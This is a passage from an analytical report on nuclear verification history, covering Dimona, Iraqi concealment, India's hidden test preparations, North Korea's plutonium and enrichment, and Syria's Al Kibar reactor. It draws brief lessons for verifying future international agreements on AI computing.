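Some people involved suspected that American officials had deliberately ignored Dimona. Brugioni and his director left their briefing with the impression that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, believed that sympathizers in the intelligence agencies had held back reports. The 1961 post-mortem instead attributed the failure to poor sharing of information and weak follow-up. This explanation fits the misfiled report and the lost Norwegian memo, but it cannot account for the U-2 photographs, which the post-mortem never mentions.

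Kennedy risked a breach with Israel to get regular visits to Dimona, so "willful blindness" describes his policy poorly. But from the first visit in 1961, the American government wanted reassurance as well as information. Kennedy and Johnson hoped to tell President Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful, so that he would not start a nuclear program or attack Israel. The scientists who went in January 1965 heard at their briefing that part of their purpose was to help Washington "reassure the Arabs". If reporters asked about their plans, they were to say that they would visit "any installations the Government considers appropriate", according to guidance in the National Security Archive's collection.

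American officials also limited their own investigation. The AEC did not want to send its regular safeguards inspectors to Dimona, because other governments might then suspect them of spying elsewhere. Johnson's advisers called Eshkol's reason for postponing the 1965 visit "flimsy", yet the visit went ahead on Israel's terms. In 1969 President Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir that accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it remained secret, and the visits ended. By then, finding the plant would have created a problem for both governments.

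### Cover stories

Israeli officials told Americans at various times that the Dimona construction site was a textile factory, a metallurgical laboratory, a weather station and part of a new university. Gomberg heard that it was an agricultural experiment station. One Israeli official told the head of the American aid mission that it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché. The textile story came from Addy Cohen, a treasury official, who told it when the American ambassador asked about the site during a helicopter tour in September 1960. That December he told American diplomats that the story "was our story at the time", but in 2015 he said he had made it up on the spot.

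Photographs of the reactor dome ended the story that Dimona was a textile plant, and anyone who had compared Israel's explanations would have seen that they could not all be true. The replacement story, that Dimona was a research reactor, lasted much longer because the building did contain a reactor. Disproving it would have required evidence about the fuel and the plutonium. Iraq's claim that Tarmiya made transformers was weaker because the plant's power supply contradicted it. Syria later disguised the outside of its reactor building to hide the reactor from satellites rather than from visitors.

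### Cleared sites and moved equipment

The Israelis could not move the plant at Dimona, so they had to control where visitors went. After the Gulf War, Iraq could not rely on restricting visitors, because the Security Council had given inspectors access to suspected sites. Instead, it stripped the buildings at Tuwaitha and moved the calutron parts by truck.

Moving heavy equipment exposes it to view, which is how inspectors found Iraq's magnets. Traces can also remain after the equipment is gone. Inspectors found them in swipe samples from Iraq, and later at sites that Iran had cleaned or razed.

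Documents are much easier to hide than magnets. Iraq hid a large archive on its banned weapons in the autumn of 1991, according to FAS's *Military Industrialization Corporation (MIC)*. Inspectors seized the bomb design papers in Baghdad at about the same time, which may have shown the Iraqis the risk of leaving an archive unprotected. The inspectors got the hidden papers almost four years later, and only because an insider defected.

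### Partial admissions

Iraq repeatedly admitted what inspectors could already prove and withheld the rest. It amended its first nuclear declaration of April 1991 after eight days, and when it admitted to enrichment in July, it still left out its work on a bomb. David Kay, who led the inspection that found papers on the bomb work, says that after the ceasefire "just about every detail that emanated from Baghdad thereafter was misleading" (quoted in Middle East Policy Council's *how saddam almost built his bomb*).

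Iraq handled its biological program in the same way. The Security Council had set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to remove Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted growing anthrax bacteria and making botulinum toxin, but denied putting either into weapons.

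On the night of 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the organizer of the weapons programs, drove to Jordan with his brother and their wives. The Iraqi government had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything he knew. On 20 August, as UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, was leaving Baghdad, Iraqi officials diverted his party to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. The IAEA reported that the farm buildings contained more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents. Ekeus and an IAEA official first interviewed Kamel two days later, in Amman (UNSCOM's *Note for the File*), so his defection had produced the archive before they questioned him.

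The inspectors had reasons to doubt that the archive was complete. The Independent reported at the time that the papers, disks and videos looked surprisingly clean for something stored on a chicken farm. According to an account published by PBS, UNSCOM's staff found that the biological files described research but contained nothing about loading germs into warheads. Iraq admitted that month to having filled biological weapons and to the crash program of 1990, but it kept refusing access to other archives. UNSCOM called this a "strategic decision" in a text that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents*.

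Independent records are the best check on a partial admission. Foreign suppliers' records of growth medium sales, which Baghdad could not edit, contradicted Iraq's first account of its biological program. A defector can contradict a false account when no outsider has recorded the facts. Partial admissions also damaged Iraq in the long run, since years of false declarations led analysts to read later gaps in its records as evidence of hidden weapons.

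### Watching the inspectors

A state can hide much more if it knows where inspectors are going and when. At Dimona, the Israelis knew this weeks ahead because they set the date. In Iraq, government escorts accompanied the teams, and the inspectors assumed their hotel rooms were bugged. The inspectors caught the convoy at Fallujah in June 1991 only after they stopped giving notice.

Surprise inspections worked less well once Iraq was willing to refuse inspectors entry. Kay told the US Senate, in *Iraq Beyond the Crisis Du Jour*, that Iraq had a major deception effort in place by 1995-96. When inspectors got past it, Iraqi officials denied them access and threatened violence. Inspectors can infer from a refusal that a site may be worth seeing, but the refusal also gives the host time to empty it. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and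 did not return until 2002.

India used similar knowledge to hide test preparations from satellites. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador showed Indian officials one of the pictures, and India called off the test. But the Indians also learned from the warning which signs had given them away. When they prepared again in 1998, they worked mostly at night, returned vehicles to their usual places before morning, covered cables, and dressed the scientists as soldiers. They also knew roughly when the satellites would pass. On 11 May India carried out its first nuclear tests since 1974, and the CIA learned of them from the Indian government's announcement.

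India's new governing party had openly promised to make the country a nuclear weapons state. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that officials had still assumed the party's leaders would see the drawbacks of testing as Washington did. An analyst who took the promise seriously would have had reason to request more frequent images of Pokhran. *Dimona Revealed* ranks the Israeli case as the worse failure because it lasted longer and involved more misread information. India had to hide only a few weeks of final preparations at a site the Americans already knew.

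## Physical traces: environmental samples and North Korea's plutonium

The IAEA inspectors who went to North Korea in 1992 could take measurements, unlike the American scientists at Dimona, who had to rely on what their hosts told them. The inspectors wiped dust from equipment at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and by July their results contradicted what North Korea had declared. Working out how much plutonium was missing was much harder, and no outsider has ever done it with confidence.

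### What a swipe can reveal

Environmental sampling works because every nuclear process releases a little material, however tight the seals, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*. Inspectors collect this material by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths 10 centimeters square. They first swipe their own clothing so that the laboratory can recognize any particles they brought with them, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna screens and codes the cloths, then sends them to a network of approved laboratories in other countries, a chemist told Spectroscopy (2025).

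These laboratories analyze the swipes in two ways. Bulk analysis measures the average composition of everything on the cloth. It is very sensitive, but the average can hide a single enriched particle. If a cloth held a thousand uranium particles of equal size, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 90 percent, the average enrichment would be 0.8 percent, barely above the natural 0.7 percent. Particle analysis measures the particles one at a time, so it can find the enriched one.

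NS Energy describes one way to measure the uranium isotopes in individual particles. Technicians mount the particles on a plastic plate and put it in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments scar the plastic, and an analyst uses the scars to find the particles worth measuring. A mass spectrometer then turns each chosen particle into ions and sorts them by mass, which gives the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Newer instruments fire a beam of ions at the particles and measure the ions it knocks loose.

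That ratio hardly changes with time, because the half-lives of the two isotopes are about 700 million and 4.5 billion years. A particle enriched to 90 percent will still be 90 percent enriched decades after the plant that made it has closed or switched to making reactor fuel. Cleaning the plant does not reliably remove the evidence, because the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. Stephan Vogt, who heads the IAEA laboratory, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains no matter how much you clean.

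A particle shows what someone made, but it may have been made elsewhere. Iran blamed imported centrifuge parts for particles that inspectors found there. Cochran cites Marvin Miller's judgment that particle analysis has greatly improved the IAEA's ability to catch a declared plant making highly enriched uranium. But sampling cannot detect a plant that makes too much of a permitted material. If the plant secretly makes extra reactor-grade uranium, for example, the extra particles look just like the declared ones. A hidden plant could then enrich this uranium further, and could be much smaller than one that started with natural uranium.

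### Signs that travel farther

Swipes require access to the building or its surroundings. Governments and inspectors can look for some other signs from farther away.

| Sign | Source | Range | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium particles | Almost any handling of the material | Mainly the building and its surroundings | Inspectors need access, and particles can arrive on equipment from elsewhere |
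| Krypton-85 gas | Used reactor fuel, when a reprocessing plant cuts it up or dissolves it | Tens of kilometers or more, depending on the amount and the wind | Civilian reprocessing plants release the same gas, and a reading does not pinpoint its source |
| Heat | Reactors above all, since they must get rid of most of the energy they produce | Infrared sensors on satellites can see it | A state can discharge the heat into a river or through buried pipes |
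| Steam | Cooling towers, and boilers that serve reprocessing plants | Satellites can see it in clear weather | The same boilers may heat ordinary buildings |
| Liquid and solid waste | Reprocessing, in large volumes | Satellites can see tanks and trenches under construction | Earth can cover the site, and only samples can show what is inside |

Krypton-85 is the most useful of these for finding secret reprocessing. Fission produces it inside reactor fuel, where it stays until someone opens the fuel. It does not react with other substances, so a plant cannot easily trap it, and its half-life of almost 11 years keeps it in the air for a long time. This persistence is also a problem, because decades of civilian and military reprocessing have left a background that varies with the weather.

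Tracing the gas to its source is also difficult. In July 2003, American officials told reporters that sensors near North Korea's borders had detected krypton-85, and that wind patterns suggested it came from a second, hidden reprocessing plant rather than from Yongbyon. Nobody has publicly confirmed that such a plant existed.

The IAEA does not routinely use wide-area air sampling. Searching a country this way would take many sampling stations, or aircraft, and weather models to trace each reading to a source. This would be expensive, and civilian releases would cause false alarms. The method would also be of little use for finding centrifuge plants, because they leak so little. The Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling only after the IAEA's Board has approved its use and the procedures for it, which the Board has apparently never done. Inspectors instead sample places they already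 have a reason to visit.

Steam is easier to monitor but harder to interpret, because reprocessing plants use it both while they are separating plutonium and afterwards, when they treat the waste. Steam alone therefore cannot show when separation ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) associates steam production at Yongbyon with a reprocessing campaign in 2025 and gives 4 to 6 kilograms as a reasonable estimate of the plutonium that North Korea separated. That estimate comes from what is known about the reactor.

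### What North Korea declared in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) says that American intelligence noticed a reactor under construction at Yongbyon in the early or mid-1980s. The reactor started up in 1986. In 1989 the press reported that a long, narrow building nearby might be a plant for separating plutonium.

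North Korea sent the IAEA its initial declaration on 4 May 1992. It listed the building as a "Radiochemical Laboratory" and said that operators had separated a small amount of plutonium there from damaged fuel rods, in a single campaign in 1990. The operators reportedly recovered about 90 of the roughly 130 grams in the rods and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Ninety grams is little more than 1 percent of a significant quantity. Albright calculates that the campaign would have required only about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods.

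Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited the building that month. It was 180 meters long, six stories high, and about 80 percent complete. North Korean officials told him that they had separated a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in the 1970s and had then begun building this plant without first building a pilot plant. Some Western officials suspected that North Korea had built a pilot plant that nobody had found.

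The inspectors who followed took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the residues in the equipment. North Korea cooperated at this stage. Its technicians even improvised a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and the officials said some of the technicians received excessive doses of radiation doing so. The North Koreans probably did not expect the samples to reveal so much.

### Dating the plutonium

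The IAEA could tell when the plant had purified plutonium by measuring americium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the process starts again from almost zero. Each americium atom that appears afterwards was once an atom of plutonium-241. Adding the two together therefore gives the original amount of plutonium-241, and comparing this with what remains gives the age:

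age = (1/λ) ln(1 + Am-241/Pu-241)

Here λ is the decay constant, ln 2 divided by 14.3 years, or about 0.0485 per year. The formula ignores the decay of the americium, which is negligible over a few years. An atom ratio of about 0.05 means the plutonium is one year old, 0.10 means two years, and 0.16 means three.

The inspectors swiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handled newly purified plutonium. According to Albright, the americium indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

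Mixing plutonium of different ages can distort these dates. If a sample contained equal amounts from 1989 and 1991, an analyst measuring it in 1992 would find an average ratio of about 0.10, which would look like the single operation in 1990 that North Korea had declared. Laboratories therefore have to measure samples from different places separately. Contamination with older plutonium, or with americium that the purification failed to remove, makes a sample look older than it is. It might therefore explain an apparent date of 1989, but it cannot make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1991.

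Purifying the same plutonium again in 1991 could also explain the americium dates, because it would have reset the clock without any new fuel. The IAEA therefore needed other evidence to show that operators had processed more fuel than they declared.

The IAEA got this evidence from the mix of plutonium isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain the same share of plutonium-240, but the shares in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium North Korea had presented. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) adds that neither the plutonium nor the waste matched the reactor history North Korea had given for the fuel.

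In April 1993, Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match", so there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The declared plutonium must have left waste that inspectors had not seen, and the waste they had sampled must have come from making plutonium that North Korea had not declared.

In a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea said that staff had put solution from the earlier experiment into the waste tank, and that it had told Blix so in May 1992. This might explain the odd isotopes in the tank, but not the glove box findings, and North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies might have innocent explanations, but not those involving the glove boxes.

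### The waste sites and the special inspection

The samples had shown that the declaration was wrong, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors can determine a material's composition from a swipe, but they can learn little about its quantity.

The waste could have helped answer this question. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate the declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic meters, and 10 kilograms would have left 2,000.

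American satellite images showed two places where such waste might be. One was an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a layout typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors and very similar to one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later images showed that North Korea had covered the North Korean site with earth and planted trees and shrubs there. The nearby waste site that North Korea had declared was new and hardly used.

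The other was a building about 50 meters long and 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Two IAEA officials visited it in September 1992 and saw a one-story building with military equipment inside. Older satellite images showed that it had two stories. North Korea had piled earth around the lower story, and trenches that might have held pipes had once run from the laboratory to the building. The officials had no instruments for finding a hidden basement, and the IAEA received the images only after their visit.

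Blix first asked for another informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. The IAEA had never before requested one at an undeclared location. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear program. It also objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore other information that bore on them.

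This mattered to the members of the IAEA's Board, who might have hesitated to act on American pictures alone. They saw the images at a closed meeting and on 25 February agreed, without a vote, to call for access and give Blix a month to report back. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which on 11 May merely invited North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but never admitted inspectors to the two sites.

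If North Korea began separating plutonium in 1989, confirming that it had separated more than it declared took about three years. The first leads came earlier. American intelligence knew about the reactor before it started up, and the press had reported on the suspected separation plant by 1989. The findings became public in early 1993.

### From a false declaration to the missing plutonium

To estimate how much plutonium was missing, analysts had to combine the samples with other information. Albright begins with an upper limit on what the reactor could make:

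plutonium in kilograms per year = P × C × 365 × 0.9 × 10⁻³

P is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts, and C is its output as a share of what it would produce at continuous full power. A 25-megawatt reactor running at 80 percent makes about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. But North Korea's reactor had run poorly at first, and the formula cannot be used to determine how much of the plutonium North Korea had taken out.

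The samples' plutonium-240 content indicated how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and from this Albright estimated that each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The number of tonnes removed had to come from intelligence. American officials said the reactor had shut down in 1989 for about 70 days, long enough to remove at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. Multiplying the two figures gives 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. If North Korea had instead processed more fuel from its small research reactor, the missing amount might have been only a few tens of grams.

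The IAEA had a second chance to settle the question in 1994, when North Korea shut down the reactor to replace its fuel. The agency wanted to measure a few hundred rods selected from known positions in the core. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have absorbed more radiation than replacements loaded in 1989, so the measurements could have shown whether North Korea had replaced the first load of fuel. Inspectors needed to know each rod's position because radiation levels vary greatly across the core.

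North Korea had said unloading would take two months. Instead, it worked around the clock with an extra machine and removed nearly half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods once they were in the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June the IAEA declared that the chance was gone.

Removing the fuel this way destroyed evidence even though inspectors watched part of the unloading and knew where the rods were afterwards.

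*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes how the United States then decided to accept uncertainty about North Korea's past plutonium production if the country stopped making more. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors would not see the waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was finished, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. The agreement broke down before the project reached that point.

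This was a reasonable bargain, since the fuel North Korea had just unloaded held about 25 kilograms of plutonium by Albright's estimate, more than the highest estimates of what was missing. But it didn't settle how much was missing. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* still gave a worst case of roughly 10 kilograms. By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and said that it had reprocessed the stored fuel. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

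The parties to an AI agreement could face a similar problem. If a data center's records did not match its electricity use, inspectors would know that the declaration was wrong, but they might not know what the undeclared computing had produced. They would need further access to find out, and the state could refuse it.

### Uranium enrichment leaves a smaller footprint

The Yongbyon reactor produces about 25 megawatts of heat and makes less than one significant quantity of plutonium a year. The small centrifuge plant in Miller's estimate could make about a bomb's worth of uranium a year using less than 0.1 megawatts of power. It would need no reprocessing, so it would release no krypton-85 and leave none of the highly radioactive waste that the IAEA was looking for in 1992.

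In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew North Korea had a secret enrichment program. The United States said the officials admitted it, but North Korea then denied that they had. The evidence consisted largely of purchases, including dealings with the Pakistani supplier A. Q. Khan, and the United States did not publicly identify an enrichment plant. By 2007, American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that the program was continuing.

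Traces then turned up by accident. American officials said in 2007 and 2008 that laboratories had found highly enriched uranium on aluminum that North Korea had handed over to show that its imported tubes had an innocent use, and on operating records from the plutonium reactor. The particles suggested that North Korea had enriched uranium or handled equipment from a country that had. They could not show whether North Korea had an enrichment plant or where it might be.

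Confirmation came in November 2010, when North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. His hosts said that it contained 2,000 centrifuges and made fuel for a power reactor. Hecker saw the machines but could not measure what they produced. The hall was in a building that IAEA inspectors had known before North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built the hall from scratch in 18 months, which suggested that it already had another plant elsewhere. The program's starting date is still uncertain. Outsiders first saw a plant eight years after the public accusation, at a time North Korea chose.

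Inspectors have not returned since 2009, so the IAEA depends on satellite images and published information, which still reveal a good deal about the reactors. In November 2026 the IAEA reported signs that the plutonium reactor was in its seventh operating cycle and that a newer reactor at Yongbyon had been running since late April, according to Al Momento's *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear* (2026).

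Images are less informative about enrichment. Construction of a new building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024, and the outside was largely finished by early June 2025, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), a Washington think tank. That month, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the building resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. By April 2026, images also showed generators, fuel tanks and cooling units. Grossi expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity, but he called any rise in production "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026).

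North Korea again provided the view inside when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026. The IAEA identified the plant by comparing the photographs with satellite images of the new building. In its August report, the agency estimated that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, on two floors (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). The report also described signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had begun operating in January (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*). But the IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges, their performance or how much they ran (Financial News, 2026).

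Outside analysts have to fill these gaps with assumptions. VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, estimated that Yongbyon and Kangson together could produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). This would be 13 or 14 significant quantities. The number of sites is also uncertain. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a third suspected location, at Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea was operating four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

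On 18 November 2026, Grossi reported another extension, this time to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. Construction had begun in mid-September, and the outside was complete by late October.

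## Images from above: Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Analysts who study satellite images of Yongbyon already know what most of its buildings are for, but in eastern Syria in the early 2000s, they did not know where to look. With North Korean help, Syria was building a reactor much like Yongbyon's at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. American satellites photographed the building, but nobody could identify it until photographs from inside turned up in 2007. By the time the IAEA heard about the site a year later, Israel had bombed it and Syria had cleared away the ruins.

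Much of the public evidence comes from a press briefing that unnamed American officials gave on 24 April 2008. The transcript is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

### Why the building did not look like a reactor

By 2001 American agencies had their first leads, which were about dealings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. After rereading older reports, they concluded that the dealings had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know what it involved or where it was taking place. Construction of the reactor had probably started in 2001. In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region, so analysts searched images of the area and found a large, unidentified building in a desert canyon.

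The reactor building was already complete on the outside. The only good older images showed much the same thing, so analysts had missed the stage of construction when the reactor's shape was visible. After finishing the main hall, whose profile resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, the Syrians had added thin curtain walls and a light false roof, which hid the profile. Much of the building was also underground. Outside experts who studied the site after the bombing called it the "Box on the Euphrates".

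The building also seemed to lack the equipment a reactor needs. One official listed a massive electrical supply, massive ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system.

Syria did not need cooling towers because it could cool the reactor with river water. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent the water through heat exchangers, and another pipe would have returned it to the river. Removing 25 megawatts of heat, about the output of the Yongbyon reactor, takes roughly 600 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. The Euphrates could easily supply that much. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), some other reactors of this type also have no cooling towers.

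The site had no visible power lines because Syria had buried the high-voltage equipment that supplied it, and because the reactor would not generate any electricity to carry away. Once analysts knew the building was a reactor, the missing lines became evidence that it was built to make plutonium.

The site had no visible air defenses either. President Bashar al-Assad later cited this to dispute the American account, asking whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site "not guarded by anti-aircraft guns" (Associated Press (2008)). But guns would have drawn attention, and Iraq had also put none at Tarmiya. A state hiding a data center could use some of these methods, such as cooling it from a river and burying the power cables.

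### The photographs from inside

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. American officials would say only that they had "acquired" the photographs. According to later press accounts, Israeli intelligence copied them from a Syrian official's computer, but neither the American briefing nor the IAEA's reports confirm this.

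The photographs showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel, surrounded by small pipes for cooling water, and then the liner inside a concrete shell. Another photograph showed the tops of the vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, in an arrangement similar to Yongbyon's. The officials said that only North Korea had built gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors in the previous 35 years. A reporter pointed out that the design was an old British one, long available to others, so the resemblance alone did not prove that North Koreans had helped.

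Analysts still had to show that the photographs came from this building. They traced the interior from one photograph to the next, from a crawlspace to a wall to a window with a ventilation duct coming out of it. The satellite images showed the same duct at the same window, and the other windows, doors and holes in the walls also matched. The satellite images had not been enough to identify the reactor, but they made it much harder to dismiss the photographs as fakes.

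Analysts also considered other uses for the building. It had no fuel tanks or turbines for an oil-fired power plant, and no pipes led away from the site for irrigation or water treatment. They told President George W. Bush four things, with different levels of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched the satellite images |
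| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards | The design, a cargo shipment in 2006, and North Korean nuclear officials in the area |
| The plutonium was for weapons | Low | No other plausible use for the reactor, but no direct evidence of weapons work |

"Low" described the amount of evidence. The officials believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other reason for Syria to accept the cost and political risk. But they had not found the rest of a weapons program. They knew of no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar, and when reporters asked where Syria would get its uranium, they had nothing to share. One official said that "previous experience" had taught the agencies to separate evidence from assessment.

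### The strike and the cleared site

Israel bombed the building early on 6 September 2007 but did not publicly admit it until March 2018. The reactor contained no fuel. From the outside it looked ready to start, although the Americans thought it might need weeks or months of testing.

Syria then spent about seven weeks removing the evidence. Workers covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night, and cut holes in the building, probably to take out heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what was left, and by the end of the month they had buried the debris. They later put up a light metal building on the site.

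The destruction made satellite images more informative for a while. The bombing and demolition removed the light walls and roof but left the heavily reinforced concrete, including the vessel and the rooms for the heat exchangers. Their layout matched a computer model that analysts had built from the photographs. Inspectors later got similar information from two governments' images and from a radar image that the IAEA bought.

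The United States published its evidence on 24 April 2008. Outsiders had known since the previous autumn that Israel had carried out a raid, but not what it had hit. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a post on a blog for arms control specialists, responded to news of the photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence." Construction and the first leads both date from about 2001, so American agencies took about six years to confirm the reactor. The public learned what it was a year after that.

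### What the inspectors could still establish

IAEA inspectors reached Al Kibar on 23 June 2008. Syria told them that the building had been a missile-related military installation and that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. But the inspectors found the buried high-voltage equipment, and all the river pumps were working.

Syria also said that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about 5 kilometers away. But satellite images showed that before the bombing, the pumping system had pipes to and from the destroyed building and no connection to the plant. Syria connected it to the plant afterwards. The IAEA calculated that the pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and saw no reason for a missile building to need so much water.

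The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered this unlikely because of their form and distribution, but could not determine where they came from. The samples also contained graphite, which this type of reactor uses in large amounts, but the pieces were too small to show whether it was pure enough for a reactor.

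Another clue was that between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the use listed in the shipping documents was filtering acid. After the bombing, the commission stopped the deliveries.

Syria did not let the inspectors return to the site, see the removed debris and equipment, or visit three other places that some governments had linked to the reactor. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the case to the Security Council.

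### The fuel that satellites had not revealed

In March 2024, Assad's government agreed to work with the IAEA again. Inspectors took samples at the three linked sites that year and found many processed uranium particles at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of uranium concentrate to uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, the new government said it could not explain the particles, but it let inspectors return to the site in June 2025 and agreed to cooperate fully.

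The largest find came in 2026, after Syria notified the IAEA of another undeclared site on 17 July. Inspectors went there in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to a Reuters report (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel itself at an undeclared plant. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so if the Syrian reactor was similar in size, the rods amounted to roughly one full load.

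The find showed how Syria would have fueled the reactor, one of the main puzzles of 2008. Excavation at Al Kibar also uncovered more of the cooling system.

Press accounts of the IAEA's confidential report disagree about how firmly it identified the bombed building as a reactor. Reuters first reported that the IAEA had confirmed a reactor under construction, but a week later it used the words "very likely" again in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) quotes the still more cautious phrase in its title. The difference in wording matters little because there is now evidence of the fuel and the cooling system. On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach.

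The purpose of the plutonium is still an inference. Grossi said that the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type very efficient at making weapons material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

### Why the IAEA heard so late

The United States considered its evidence conclusive in the spring of 2007, months before Israel's strike, but the IAEA did not receive the information until the spring of 2008. In its 2011 report, the agency regretted the delay and Israel's use of force before inspectors could "establish the facts". The Arms Control Association, an American research group, points out that inspectors arrived nearly ten months after the bombing because they lacked information.

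The delay weakened the case against Syria. Before September 2007, inspectors could have measured the vessel and tested blocks of graphite instead of specks. Syria also could not have attributed any uranium particles they found to Israeli missiles.

Syria might still have refused to admit inspectors. It had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA would probably have had to request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea in 1993. A refusal would at least have brought the dispute to the Board while the building was still standing. Syria could have stripped out equipment in the meantime, but it could hardly have removed a reinforced concrete reactor vessel unnoticed.

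Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal violations but withhold such evidence because they fear exposing their intelligence sources and methods. An international organization can reduce this problem if it can study and act on secret information without circulating it widely. Using data on intelligence disclosures and known cases of proliferation, Carnegie and Carson find that governments shared more after the IAEA improved its ability to protect intelligence, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became less common. Other reforms that strengthened inspections in the 1990s may account for some of that decline.

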